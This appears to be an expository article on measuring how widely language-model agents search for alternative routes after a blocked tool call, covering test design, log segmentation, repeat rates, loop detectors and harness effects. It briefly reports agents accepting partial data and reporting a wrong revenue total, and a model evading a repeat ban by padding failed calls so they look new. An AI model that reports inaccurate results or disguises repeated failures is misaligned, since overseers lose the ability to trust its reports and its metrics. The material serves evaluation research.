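# Measuring the diversity and novelty of the routes an agent tries after a failure

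## What is being measured, with an example of two blocked agents

The diversity and novelty of an agent's attempts after a failure are measures of how widely a language model looks for another way to do a task once its first way stops working. If a server goes down or a file turns out to be empty, for example, the model may repeat the same command, reword it slightly, or try to get the same result by other means. The measures quantify these responses using the log of the run. People who test AI systems want them mainly to distinguish an agent that replans from one that retries by habit, a difference that some offer as evidence that a model pursues goals. Much of the method comes from ecology, automated planning and recommender systems, where researchers had to count kinds of things, and decide when two things are of the same kind, long before language models could run commands.

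### Agents, blocks and routes

An *agent* is a language model that acts in an environment through tool calls, such as running a query or opening a page, and receives the result of each call before making the next. The *harness* is the software around the model that runs these calls, records the results and determines what the model receives next. As Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out, a test of "an agent" always tests the model and the harness together.

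The harness affects how often an agent repeats a failed call. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested several harnesses on small open models and found that deleting the failed call from the record, to give the model a fresh start, made exact repeats 2.6 times as common. A model that always picks its most likely output will write the same call whenever it is given the same context, so these repeats should be attributed to the harness rather than the model.

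A run's *trajectory* is its full ordered log. Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, write it as τ = (o₀, r₁, a₁, o₁, r₂, a₂, o₂, …), where o₀ holds the instruction and the first observation, and each later turn adds written reasoning r, an action a and the resulting observation o. Some logs lack the reasoning, but an analyst needs at least the actions and observations.

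A *block* is a failure that closes the route the agent was using, whether an experimenter caused it or it arose naturally. Many failures are not blocks. If an agent passes a wrong argument to a function, for example, the route stays open and the agent only has to correct the argument. *Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025) classes such mistakes as internal errors and separates them from external errors, which are beyond the agent's control. Its benchmark disables the first function an agent calls but leaves another route to the answer.

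An *attempt* is the stretch of actions between one failure and the next that pursues the blocked goal or subgoal. It may be a single call or a dozen. (Anthropic's guide uses the same word for a whole run of a task, which it also calls a trial, so the reader of several papers has to check which is meant.)

A *route* is a way of reaching the goal, identified by the resources and intermediate results it depends on rather than by its wording. Two queries to one database follow the same route however different their text, because both need a response from that database. A *route class* is a group of attempts that a person or program has judged to follow the same route; papers also call this a strategy, approach or behaviour. A *rewording* is an attempt that differs from an earlier one in text or arguments but follows the same route.

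Deciding when two routes count as different is an old difficulty in automated planning. *Bridging the Gap between Structural and Semantic Similarity in Diverse Planning* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and colleagues, 2023) compares two fifteen-step delivery plans that are identical except that one uses truck 0 and the other truck 1. On a scale from 0 to 1, a measure that counts shared actions puts their similarity at 0.25, while a measure that looks only at when each plan achieves its subgoals puts it at 1. Either number can be right, depending on what blocked the first plan. If truck 0 has a flat tyre, switching to truck 1 gets around the problem. If a landslide has blocked the road, truck 1 will be stopped too. This suggests a workable test for an agent that has been blocked, which is whether the fault that stopped the earlier attempt would also stop the new one.

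The remaining term, *temperature*, is a setting that controls how randomly a language model draws each token (a word or piece of a word) from a probability distribution. AWS's *Request and Response*, which documents Claude models on Amazon's cloud service, gives a range from 0 to 1 with 1 as the default. When the draw is random, the same agent facing the same failure may word its next query differently on two runs purely by chance. Some recent models no longer let the user change the setting. Custom values have no effect on Gemini 3.6 Flash or Gemini 3.7 Flash, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* and *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.7 Flash*. TMS Software's *Add support to Claude sonnet-5 model* quotes Anthropic as saying that Claude Sonnet 5 returns an error for any value but the default. An experimenter using these models can still observe the chance variation between runs but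 can't reduce it by lowering the temperature.

### Two blocked agents

Suppose a company asks an agent to send a manager the quarterly sales total. The agent queries the sales database and gets an error. The database is offline and stays offline. Four other routes could still produce the total without the live database: a file export of the sales records, a reporting API (an interface through which programs request figures), a dashboard page, and a finance bot that answers questions in the company chat.

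In this invented test, the experimenter blocks each of those routes as soon as an agent tries it, so the agent has to keep looking and the experimenter can see where it looks. The fault appears at the last step of the attempt. For instance, the export file opens normally, but its column of amounts is blank, so the computation fails. Listing the files, reading one and computing a total therefore count as a single attempt.

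Two agents, X and Y, begin with the same failed query and then make six further attempts each.

| Attempt | Agent X | Route class, X | Agent Y | Route class, Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Database query, wording A | Database | Database query, wording A | Database |
| 2 | Database query, wording B | Database | Database query, wording B | Database |
| 3 | Database query, wording C | Database | File export: list files, read file, compute | File export |
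| 4 | Database query, wording D | Database | Reporting API call | Reporting API |
| 5 | Database query, wording A again, character for character | Database | Dashboard page: open page, compute | Dashboard page |
| 6 | File export: list files, read file, compute | File export | The same API call again, character for character | Reporting API |

The four wordings differ from each other and from the query that first failed, but they all need the missing database. One might sum a column directly, while another might fetch the months separately and add them.

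X used two route classes and Y used four. Most of X's attempts were different ways to query a target that would not have responded to any of them. Each agent produced five distinct strings, so a program that compared only text would rate their searches as equally wide.

The two logs are also identical for the first two attempts, so an experimenter who stopped both runs there would have seen no difference between the agents. Two rewordings after an error are ordinary behaviour, and X and Y differ in what they did next.

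### Diversity, novelty and coverage

If we say from the table that Y "explored more", we could mean at least three different quantities, and an agent that scores higher on one can score lower on another.

*Diversity*, or spread, is how different a set of attempts are from one another. *One Model, Many Modes* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026), a study of creative writing and problem solving by language models, defines it as the expected dissimilarity between two answers to one prompt, E[d(y, y′)], where d can be any measure of how unlike two answers are. The calculation uses only the answers in the set. The definition assumes that the two answers are independent draws, but an agent can usually see its first four attempts when it makes its fifth. We can still compute the average dissimilarity for a trajectory, but it no longer estimates how much the model's attempts would differ if each began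 from a fresh start.

*Novelty* is how different an attempt is from a stated reference set. Chen and colleagues take the distance from each answer to the nearest member of that set, min d(y, r) over all references r, and average it over answers. A novelty score is close to meaningless without its reference set. Agent Y's file export at attempt 3 is novel compared with Y's own earlier attempts, which were all database queries, but it might be the most predictable move available compared with a list of what agents commonly do when a database fails. Singh and colleagues use "environmental novelty" differently, to mean a change in the agent's surroundings that defeats its usual strategy. That is a property of the test, and is closer to a block than to anything the agent does.

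A set can be diverse without being novel, or novel without being diverse. *Recommender Systems* (2023), a primer on software that suggests music or films, illustrates this with songs. Recommending Enya's "Orinoco Flow" alongside AC/DC's "Highway to Hell" is very diverse, though hardly anyone would find either song new, while two similar rarities would be new to the listener but not diverse. *CreativityPrism* (2025), a framework for evaluating creativity in language models, describes diversity as breadth across responses and novelty as depth in a single response.

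The gap also appears in measurements. When Chen and colleagues had a language model judge answers on a scale from 1 to 5, ordinary sampling averaged 1.92 for diversity and 1.00, the lowest possible score, for novelty. They defined novelty relative to the base model's own answers, so more answers from that model were unlikely to score well. An agent that tries the same file, API and dashboard in the same order after every database failure would show a similar pattern, because it tries several different routes within each run but nothing new from one run to the next.

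The *feasible route set* is all the routes that could reach the goal with the means left open by the first block, and *coverage* is the share of that set that the agent tried. For X and Y the set has four members: file export, reporting API, dashboard page and finance bot. The database is not in the set, so more database queries do not raise coverage, however they are written. The set is fixed at the first block, so the experimenter's later blocks do not shrink it. If they did, an agent would lose credit for a route by trying it.

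Neither agent asked the finance bot. No calculation on the attempts alone could reveal this, since diversity concerns only what the agent did and novelty compares what it did with some reference. Coverage needs a list of the possible routes, which has to come from knowledge of the environment. The list is easy to write for an invented company with four routes, but for a real company somebody has to find the routes first. In the recommender literature, coverage means something slightly different, the share of a catalogue that a system recommends to at least one user, but the denominator still comes from outside the list of recommendations.

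### Replanning and retrying

A pass-or-fail score would give X and Y the same mark, because the test prevents both from sending the total. Even when success is possible, scoring only the final result, or only whether the agent noticed a change, leaves out much of how it responds to a failure.

Singh and colleagues changed the environments of terminal tasks so that a strategy that had worked now failed, but kept the goal the same. A model then labelled each turn of the resulting runs. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 recognised the change about equally often, in 80.6% and 80.0% of runs, but GPT-5.5 went on to revise its strategy in 77.5% and Grok-4.20 in 47.1%. The models that adapted less well more often retried approaches that had already failed. An agent can therefore notice a problem without changing its strategy, and only its next attempts show whether it has changed it.

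Some retries simply repeat the failed call. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) reports that when a tool call failed or came back empty, Gemini-3-Flash often issued the same call with identical arguments at the next step. Gumaan measured how a record of the failure changes the odds of such repetition in six models of 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. The models' most likely output matched the failing call on 0% of items before the failure, and on 19% once the failure and its error message were in the context. Most of this effect came from the models' tendency to copy the call's text simply because it was in the context. These models are tiny by current standards, and the percentages may not carry over to large ones, but the result is still a good reason not to interpret a repeated call as persistence, since the agent may be copying earlier text.

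Rewording is harder to spot, because the text does change. *TEC* (2026), a dataset of people solving problems by trial and error, compares how people and language models changed their search queries between trials. People's queries moved further from the original question in meaning, while the models' queries changed mostly in wording. The best model in the comparison was GPT-4o-mini, which is long out of date, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current models.

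Park, Baek and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Beyond One Path*, with newer models and with objects in place of words. They gave eight models text-based escape-room puzzles, one of which involves getting rid of a beehive. When one principle failed, models tended to keep it and switch tools, for example by spraying the hive with a second liquid instead of trying a different approach, such as using smoke or calling an expert. Spraying the second liquid involves a new object and a new action, but it counts as a rewording because the same fault would stop it.

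Analysts who label logs by hand also have to distinguish rewordings from new routes. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark of tasks on business software, has separate labels for retrying the same action unchanged, retrying with modified parameters, switching to a different tool, and abandoning the approach for another method. Unchanged retries and abandoned approaches are easy to classify, but a switch of tool could be either a rewording or a new route. If agent X had replaced its query tool with a different program that reads the same offline database, it would have received the label for switching tools but still failed because the database was offline.

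An exact repeat can be a deliberate check rather than a habit. Servers time out and recover, and an engineer whose API call failed might well send it once more before giving up. The table alone does not show whether Agent Y's sixth attempt was such a check, made after the dashboard had also failed, or just a copy of the string from two attempts earlier.

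## Setting up the test and dividing the log into attempts

The table of attempts for agents X and Y comes from a log that lists only calls and results. The evaluator has to decide which failure to cause, how long to let the agent continue, and where one attempt ends and the next begins. Each choice can change how many routes an agent appears to have tried.

### Choosing a block and a budget

A useful block closes the route the agent is using and leaves at least one other open. If every route is closed, an agent that sensibly reports the problem and stops would score poorly on a measure of variety. *Bench2Robust* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) therefore assigns each run to one of three scenarios: the original tool works if the agent retries, the original tool keeps failing but an equivalent one works, or nothing works. A test of alternative routes needs the second scenario, in which the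 software refuses every call to the chosen tool for the whole run without executing it, so a failed attempt leaves nothing half done.

The same framework also injects random faults, but keeps them separate from the block. If a test used only random faults, its results would reflect luck as well as skill. If the sales database had come back online after X's third query, X would have finished the task just by rewording its query, and would have seemed as capable as an agent that had found the export file.

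For its retail tasks, *Bench2Robust* adds five tools that query the same data in different ways, such as searching for a product by name. The block disables one tool but leaves the data available, so using a second tool that reads the same records is a new route. If the sales database itself were offline, switching to that second tool would be a rewording of the failed attempt.

The experimenter should choose the tasks before seeing any results. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) starts from 400 candidate tasks in a public test of tool use, keeps 312 that meet conditions such as having a known sequence of calls that solves them, samples 24, and freezes that set before the first trial. A known solution shows only that the task is solvable when nothing is broken, so the experimenter still has to run the alternative route with the block in place.

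Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, built an alternative path into each of their 30 tasks. They tie each fault to a named tool and, if needed, to a piece of text in the call's arguments. The fault fires on the first matching call, and every run starts in a fresh copy of the environment. In 118 of 2,100 runs, the agent never made the targeted call, so nothing failed. It makes sense to drop these runs from a measure of what follows a failure, but they are not a random subset, because in them the agent preferred another route from the start. Runs with no fault, also included in the study, show how common that preference is.

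The block should also produce a visible error. When a tool in their test returned only part of the data, the call counted as a success and agents mostly accepted the result. One agent added up half the rows and reported total revenue of 32,000 when the correct figure was 48,750. Across the faults that returned partial or corrupted data, agents repeated the affected call at most once in 554 of 609 runs. This failure is important, but it is a poor way to study alternative routes because an agent that sees no problem has no reason to try another route.

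The budget can be a number of attempts or a number of calls. X and Y had six attempts each. If each query is one call, X used eight calls and Y used nine. Under a limit of six calls, X would have shown one route class and the start of another (a listing of the files), while Y would have finished four attempts on three route classes. A limit on calls favours routes that need only one call, while a limit on attempts lets an agent make thirty calls on a single route and have them count as one attempt. A reasonable compromise is to fix the number of attempts and set a ceiling on calls high enough that few runs will reach it.

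### Logging calls and marking failures

The harness should record every call with its arguments, its full result, and whether an injected fault fired. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026) gives rules for building faulty tools, and these rules cover most of this. Under these rules, the task, the tool, the position of the call and a seed number together determine where a fault fires, so different agents can face the same fault schedule. The harness logs each injection as a separate event, without overwriting the original data, and never presents a hard failure as a success.

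The log needs to record the results of calls as carefully as the calls themselves. *SSCBench* (2026) points out that two runs can contain the same injected fault and end the same way even though the agents had different information available. For example, a second database query is reasonable after an error that reads "query failed" but hard to defend after one that reads "offline until Monday", and a log of calls alone would not distinguish the two cases.

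Many errors in a log are harmless. The search command grep exits with an error code when it finds no match, and a test runner does so when the tests fail, which may be exactly what the agent wanted to know. Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Model Behavior through Agent Trajectories*, had a language model sort the errors in coding agents' logs into four groups:

| Label | What happened | Genuine? |
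|---|---|---|
| Tool invocation | The tool could not process the call, for example because of an unknown command or a missing file | Yes |
| Subprocess runtime | The program started and then crashed | Yes |
| Benign | An expected error code, such as a search with no match | No |
| Uncertain | The output was too short or empty to tell | Left out |

The two groups of genuine errors together contained far fewer errors than the harness's raw count. Splitting the log at every error code would therefore create many attempts that did not end in a real failure.

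Error codes can also miss failures. Many spreadsheet programs return 0 for the sum of a blank column. In the example, an agent that summed a blank column in the export file could send the manager a total of zero, and the log would contain no error. The experimenter has to define failure as not reaching the goal, here a valid total, and make the tool return an explicit error when that happens.

The harness can also retry a call on its own, often after a timeout. If it sends a query four times before showing the model an error, the server's records contain four identical queries, though the model wrote only one. Each call therefore needs a field showing whether the model or the harness issued it. Gupta and colleagues found that their harness's counters sometimes differed from the trajectory because of retries, and they trusted the trajectory.

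They also describe a case in which the surrounding software produced what looks like a change of route. The model gpt-oss-120b tried to read part of a file, but a stray formatting marker got attached to the tool's name and the harness rejected the call. The model could not see the marker. It treated the rejection as its own mistake, retried without success, and then switched to a search. They fixed the problem by having the harness discard corrupted outputs and draw new ones before anything reached the model's context, and the model's success rate on a set of coding tasks rose from 42% to about 65%. A log used to study routes should also keep the discarded outputs, marked as never shown to the model.

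### Where to cut

Once the analyst has marked the failures, each attempt ends with the result that reveals a failure, and the next begins with the following action. The query that first hit the block comes before attempt 1. The example divides easily into six attempts per agent, but real logs are harder to divide.

Suppose an agent misspells the name of the export file, gets an error and corrects the name. Under the labels in the table, this counts as a genuine tool error, but the route is still open. Starting a new attempt at the error would count the file export twice and make the agent look more repetitive than it was, so it is better to keep the slip and its correction in one attempt. Such slips are easy to tell apart from closed routes when the experimenter injected the faults, because the harness has a list of the errors it caused. With natural failures, someone has to judge whether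 a correctly written call would have worked.

An agent may also drop a route before it fails. If it lists the export files and then calls the reporting API without opening any of them, a rule that divides the log only at failures treats both steps as one attempt. An analyst would probably class that attempt as an API call, which leaves the file export out of the count. Marking dropped routes as false starts, and reporting results with and without them, at least shows how much the results depend on the rule.

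Actions not aimed at the blocked goal, such as telling the manager about the delay, stay in the log but are not part of any attempt. The last stretch of actions counts as an attempt if it succeeds. If the budget runs out partway through, the analyst should label it incomplete.

### Three ways to sample attempts

The table for X and Y uses successive attempts within one run. This design estimates what the agent does after one failure, after two, and so on, so it is the natural choice for testing whether an agent moves on from a route that doesn't work.

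These attempts are not independent, because the agent makes each one with the earlier failures in its context. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) names two things that would break independence between runs: tools that keep changes made by earlier runs, and outputs that depend on earlier outputs. Successive attempts within a run always have the second problem and often the first. Six attempts are therefore one observation of a six-step sequence, and error bars that treat them as six draws from one distribution have no clear meaning.

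A second design takes only the first alternative from each of many independent runs, each with a fresh environment and a fresh random draw. If 14 of 20 runs try the file export first, the estimated probability of that choice is 70%, and ordinary statistics apply. This design doesn't show what the agent would do if the file export failed too. The runs may also have diverged before they reached the block, in which case some of the variety in their first alternatives comes from those earlier differences.

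Restarting from a saved state removes differences in what happened before the failure. The experimenter saves the environment and the agent's context just after the failure, then lets the agent continue from that point many times. Because these branches share one history, the experimenter can use them to estimate how much the agent's next move varies after that history. The variation might be different after another history, so the experimenter needs several saved states.

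*Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes Divergence-Tree Collection, a procedure for collecting branches. It starts from a successful trajectory and chooses up to five decision points at different depths. At each point, it restores the state, keeps the original action as one branch, and prompts a model for up to three other actions. It discards any that cannot run or that duplicate an existing branch, then continues each remaining alternative to the end and records whether it succeeded.

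They built the procedure to produce training data, and compared it with collecting whole trajectories independently and pairing them where they first differed. With saved states, 56.4% of the pairs formed at or beyond the midpoint of the original trajectory. Without them, 79.3% formed in the first fifth. Independent runs separate early, so they offer few comparisons of what an agent would do from the same position late in a task. The procedure spreads its decision points on purpose, so the 56.4% is not evidence that agents naturally branch late. The procedure also needed fewer model requests per distinct successful trajectory, 28.6 against 65.3.

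A study of blocked agents would have to change two parts of this method. A separate, much larger "expert" model supplies the alternatives, and each must differ from the original action. The branches therefore show which other actions could work from that state, but not how often the tested agent would choose them. To measure the agent's own variety, the experimenter should redraw from the agent itself and keep the duplicates, because the share of duplicates is part of the result. Ko and colleagues come closer to this in a separate recovery test, where they replace one action in a successful run and let the same model continue.

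Saved states work in games and simulated shops, but nobody can restore a real company's systems after an agent has sent an email. Ko and colleagues exclude irreversible environments for this reason.

### Agents that succeed too soon

An agent that succeeds on its first alternative has no reason to try another, so its log contains one alternative route even if it could have found four. Statisticians call this cut-off *censoring*, and it means that a raw count of routes penalises competent agents.

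If the experimenter had blocked only the database, Y would have sent the total at attempt 3 and X at attempt 6, both using the export file. Each log would then contain two route classes, the database and the file export, so both agents would score two. An agent that went straight to the file export would score only one.

The example avoids this by blocking each route once the agent has tried it, but the experimenter then needs to know the routes in advance and be able to disable them. The results also describe behaviour under repeated failure, which may be quite different from behaviour after a single failure. For example, after the database, the files and the API have all failed, an agent could reasonably conclude that the whole network is down and stop looking. Once the agent has tried every route, the task is impossible, so the experimenter should end the run there and not count later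 attempts against the agent.

Comparing only first alternatives avoids censoring, since every agent that tries anything has a first one, but it ignores everything the agent tries later. X and Y both began with the same rewording of the database query, and both tried the file export as their first route other than the database, so the two runs look the same under either definition of "first alternative".

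The other remedy is to compare agents over the same number of attempts. If Y had succeeded at attempt 3, the analyst would cut X's log there too, leaving one route class for X and two for Y. This recovers the difference but discards half of X's log, and if any agent in the comparison succeeds on its first attempt, every agent is left with a single attempt. Fixing the number of runs instead wastes less data, because a success ends only the current run. Ko and colleagues count distinct successful routes over a fixed number of runs. Failed runs count toward that number, but runs that crash for technical reasons don't and have to be repeated. If an agent succeeds by the same route every time, its low count reflects a real preference.

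### Run-to-run randomness and the number of runs

Runs often differ by chance even when the experimenter injects no fault. Mehta ran four models ten times each on 200 questions and found an average of 2.3 to 4.2 distinct action sequences per ten runs, depending on the model.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) is the largest study here, with 60,000 trajectories on 500 coding tasks. They ran each task ten times with every combination of three open models, two harnesses and two temperatures. The success rate for the whole set of tasks differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of ten runs with the same setup. Setting the temperature to 0, which in theory removes the randomness, did not make the results repeatable, because rounding and the way servers batch requests still cause small differences.

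They also located the first token at which two runs differed. For one agent, the median was token 5 at its usual temperature and token 56 at temperature 0. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, the written reasoning matched for 93 tokens before one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the task.

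Most token differences presumably matter less than that one. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) located differences by tool call instead, over 1,140 runs with tools that always return the same output for the same input. When runs diverged, the first difference fell within the first two calls 60% of the time. The order of tools was fairly stable between runs, with an average similarity of 0.87 out of 1, but the arguments were less so, at 0.69. Much of the random variation was therefore in the arguments, which is where rewordings occur. For independent runs, this favours placing the block at the first call, as in the example, because the runs are likely to have different histories by the tenth.

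The number of runs needed depends on the size of the difference the experimenter wants to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference Δ between two agents at the usual 5% significance level, when single runs have standard deviation σ, each agent needs about

n = 15.7 σ² / Δ²

runs. With the median standard deviation that Bjarnason and colleagues observed, 1.5 points, this gives their figures of 9 runs for a 2-point difference and 36 for a 1-point difference. Those scores average over 500 tasks, and a count of routes on one task will usually be much noisier relative to the differences of interest. If the number of route classes in six attempts had a standard deviation of 1 between runs, detecting a difference of one class would take 16 runs per agent. A difference of two classes, like that between X and Y, would take 4, or slightly more because the formula is optimistic for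 such small samples. One run of each agent can't establish that difference.

Estimating the probability of each first alternative takes more runs. At 95% confidence, Mehta's worst-case bound on the gap between the observed share and the true one is 0.78 for three runs, 0.43 for ten and 0.30 for twenty. The bound is loose, but an exact calculation also gives wide ranges. If 5 of 10 runs choose the file export first, the true probability could be anywhere from about 0.19 to 0.81, and if 50 of 100 do, it could be anywhere from 0.40 to 0.60. Results from repeating one task also don't show how the agent behaves on other tasks, so an experimenter who wants to describe an agent in general has to divide the runs among several different blocks.

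## Counting exact repeats and loops

Repetition is the easiest thing to measure in a log that has been divided into attempts, because a program can count repeats without any information about the task. The count is therefore a good first check on whether an agent is stuck. However, it depends heavily on how similar two attempts must be to be treated as the same, and an agent can stop repeating itself word for word without trying anything new.

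### Three repeat rates

Call the action that first hit the block a₀ and the attempts after it a₁ to aₙ. A repeat rate is

R = (number of attempts from a₁ to aₙ that match an earlier failure, including a₀) / n

For the *exact repeat rate*, two attempts match only if they are identical character for character. For the *canonical repeat rate*, a program first parses each call and sorts its arguments, so a request for quarter 3 in region EU matches one for region EU in quarter 3. For the *route-level repeat rate*, two attempts match if they belong to the same route class.

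Agent X has one exact repeat, attempt 5, which copies attempt 1. Agent Y also has one, attempt 6, which copies attempt 4. Both agents therefore have an exact repeat rate of 1 in 6. Their canonical rate is also 1 in 6, because the four database wordings are different queries, not one query with its arguments reordered. A database query is usually a block of text inside a single argument, so sorting the arguments doesn't change it.

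The route-level rate is 5 in 6 for X and 3 in 6 for Y. X's first five attempts all return to the database, which had failed before attempt 1. Y returns to the database twice and to the reporting API once. Subtracting the canonical rate from the route-level rate gives the share of attempts that only reworded a failed route, which is 4 in 6 for X and 2 in 6 for Y. To compute the route-level rate, somebody has to assign the route classes, and grouping reworded attempts is much harder than comparing strings.

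Canonicalising calls seems to change little in practice. The exact and canonical rates were equal in every harness Gumaan tested. In *DeLoop*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) searched agents' logs for repeated calls to use as training examples, and found 9,294 usable examples by comparing exact strings and 9,403 by comparing canonical forms. Canonicalising is still worth doing, because it takes almost no work and rules out one easy way for an agent to look less repetitive than it is.

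The exact repeat rate also depends on the denominator. As a share of calls instead of attempts, it is 1 in 8 for X and 1 in 9 for Y. Gumaan divides by the number of failed calls only. Any of these denominators is defensible, but rates from different studies can't be compared unless they use the same one.

### How many repeats make a loop

A loop detector is a rule for deciding that a run is stuck. In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested two open models, labelled Model E and Model F, on cybersecurity challenges. Their detector flagged a run when the agent called the same tool with the same arguments on three or more consecutive turns. It flagged 28.9% of Model E's runs and 12.4% of Model F's.

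Other rules also compare the results of calls. OpenHands, a platform for coding agents, flags an agent that gets the same observation from the same action four times in a row, according to Chen and colleagues. Their own stricter rule counts any call whose canonical form and result both match those of an earlier step, however long ago, and classifies a run as looping after a single match.

In *Stop Going in Circles*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) count how often an agent takes the same action in the same observed state, and treat the third time as a loop. The state consists of facts such as the agent's location and what it is carrying, but excludes the step number and the growing history, which would make every step look new.

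| Rule | What must match | Occurrences needed | Must they be consecutive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seah and colleagues | Tool and arguments | 3 | Yes |
| OpenHands | Action and observation | 4 | Yes |
| Chen and colleagues | Canonical call and observation | 2 | No |
| Yu and colleagues | Action and the state before it | 3 | No |

Suppose an agent alternates between two failed queries, A, B, A, B, A, B, and gets the same error each time. The two rules that require consecutive repeats never flag it. The rule in *DeLoop* flags it at the third step and the state-action rule at the fifth. Yu and colleagues found a similar cycle in a household task, where Jev, a fast model that picks from a list of actions without written reasoning, kept examining, opening and closing a microwave with a tomato inside. Without intervention, it reached the 100-step limit.

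A rule that ignores results can also flag useful repeats. Seah and colleagues' example of a repetitive action is an agent that typed "HEAD NORTH" into a terminal session three times. If the command moved a character through a text game, those may have been three useful steps.

None of the four rules distinguishes X from Y. Three flag neither agent, because each repeated a call only once. The rule in *DeLoop* flags both, provided the error messages match byte for byte. A timestamp or request number in the error would make an old result look new, so the analyst should remove these before comparing.

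Counting distinct calls doesn't separate X and Y much either. X made seven distinct calls and Y made eight, with one redundant call each. Seah and colleagues use the number of distinct tool messages as a rough indicator of approach diversity, and the total minus that number as an indicator of unproductive search. They acknowledge that the method doesn't fully capture how an agent approaches a problem.

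The measured rate of repetition depends on how a repeat is defined. Chen and colleagues applied several definitions to the same runs, in which the model Qwen3-8B solved coding puzzles through tool calls. With the agent's full history in context, 28.6% of runs contained an exact loop under their rule, while 75.7% contained a near-duplicate, meaning a call to the same tool with different arguments that either returned the same result or differed only by a small edit.

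They chose to count exact loops, partly because near-duplicates were more common in successful runs. That is reasonable for ordinary tasks, which often require calling a tool repeatedly with slightly different arguments. It is a poor choice after a block, because most of X's attempts are near-duplicates that call the same query tool with different arguments and get the same error.

The amount of repetition measured can also depend on whether runs or steps are counted. On a navigation task, Yu and colleagues found repeats in 64 of Jev's 100 runs, but repeats made up 84% of all its steps, since a stuck run continues to the step limit and contributes more steps than a successful one. Longer runs also have more chances to contain a loop. In the Qwen3-8B runs with full history, the share of steps that were loops rose from 2.3% in the first five steps to 13.9% in the sixteenth to twentieth. When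 agents' runs differ in length, it is fairer to compare these shares at the same point in the run.

### Why a model repeats a call that failed

Harnesses normally leave a failed call and its error message in the context, on the assumption that the model will learn from them. Gumaan tested that assumption on six small models. Take a context C, a call a that fails there, and the resulting error message o. The *corrective gain* of the failure record is

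G = log π(a | C) − log π(a | C, a, o)

where π(a | C) is the probability that the model writes the call a when given context C. If the record discourages a repeat, G is positive.

It was negative for all six models. On simulated office tasks, it averaged −17.4, or roughly −1 per token of the call, which multiplies each token's odds by about 2.8. When the models chose from a fixed list of four candidate calls, their probability of choosing the failed one rose from 0.06 before the failure to 0.54 after it.

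A failure adds two things to the context: the text of the call, and the information that it failed. To separate their effects, Gumaan replaced the error with a neutral observation, n, which acknowledges the call without indicating whether it worked. The change then splits into two terms:

−G = [log π(a | C, a, n) − log π(a | C)] + [log π(a | C, a, o) − log π(a | C, a, n)]

The first bracket is the copying term, the effect of having the call's text in the context. The second is the meaning term, the extra effect of including the information that the call failed. For the largest model on the office tasks, copying accounts for 11.7 of the total 13.9 and meaning for 2.2. If the model had understood the error and acted on it, the meaning term would have been large and negative.

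Copying accounted for 83% of the effect overall. In a second test, three of the models repaired short programs and saw real Python errors. The meaning term there was slightly negative, so the error messages apparently helped these models slightly, but far too little to offset the copying.

A neutral message such as "Call recorded" might sound like mild good news, which would distort the split, so Gumaan also tried a false report that the call had succeeded. Five of the six models were slightly more likely to repeat the failed call after the error than after the report of success, though for two of them the difference was within the margin of error. When the same call had failed twice, the log-probability of writing it again was another 3.3 higher than after one failure.

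The next experiment let one model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, act freely on 24 office tasks with up to six steps each, always taking its most likely output. With the standard harness, 31% of its failed calls were exact repeats of a call that had already failed in the same run. Changing the harness gave these results:

| What the harness did after a failure | Exact repeats among failed calls | Runs ending in a loop | Tasks solved |
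|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the call and the error (standard) | 31% | 29% | 42% |
| Kept both, with an instruction not to repeat failed calls | 24% | 17% | 58% |
| Replaced the call with a short description of the failure | 16% | 8% | 33% |
| Deleted the call and the error | 80% | 67% | 33% |
| Kept both, but blocked the exact text of failed calls | 8% | 12% | 42% |
| Used the description and blocked the text | 7% | 4% | 33% |

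With only 24 tasks, the changes in exact repeats are clear for deletion and the two harnesses that blocked text, but not for the instruction or the description alone. The instruction raised the number of tasks solved, but Gumaan could not identify why. Deletion did badly because it restored the context that had produced the failed call. This effect would presumably be weaker with random sampling.

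### Fewer repeats without new routes

A model can keep sending nearly the same call even when the text of its failed calls is blocked. In this table, the ban lowered the canonical rate as far as the exact rate, and Gumaan concludes from this that the model wrote genuinely different calls, but one of the logs printed in the paper contains a counterexample. The model had to save a converted distance to a file, but its call contained an argument that the software could not parse. Under the standard harness, it sent this call five times. Under the ban, it sent the call once, and then four more times with pieces of the error message attached as an extra argument.

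The exact repeat rate in that run fell from 4 in 5 to zero, yet every call still contained the faulty argument. Sorting the arguments would not have exposed the repeats, because the added argument makes each call look new. Gumaan picked this task because it had the most exact repeats under the standard harness, so the run doesn't show how common the behaviour is. It does show that the repeat rate can fall without the agent trying new routes. If someone added the same ban to X's harness, attempt 5 might become a fifth wording of the database query. X's exact rate would then drop to zero while its route-level rate stayed at 5 in 6.

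Another reason not to treat these rates as evidence about routes is that most of the failures in the study were mistakes, such as a misspelled tool name or a missing argument, rather than blocks. An agent that corrected the call would have a low exact repeat rate without looking for another route.

A ban on repeats can also hide repetition if it blocks an action only after the model has chosen it. Chen and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B a harness that refused repeated calls and returned the earlier result with a warning. The share of runs with loops among executed calls fell from 57.3% to 5.7%, but the agent still proposed a call it had already made in 71.3% of runs, compared with 69.8% without the blocker. An evaluator who logged only executed calls would have missed these repeated proposals. Yu and colleagues also cut repeats, from 5,462 to about 40, by forcing Jev to choose other actions on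 the navigation task, but 38 of 100 tasks remained unsolved.

Gumaan did not test whether failure records have the same effect on frontier models, which are far larger. Within each model family, the effect was milder on the larger model. A line fitted through all six models reaches zero corrective gain at about 38 billion parameters, but leaving out one model at a time shifts that point to between 20 and 79 billion, and Gumaan advises against relying on it.

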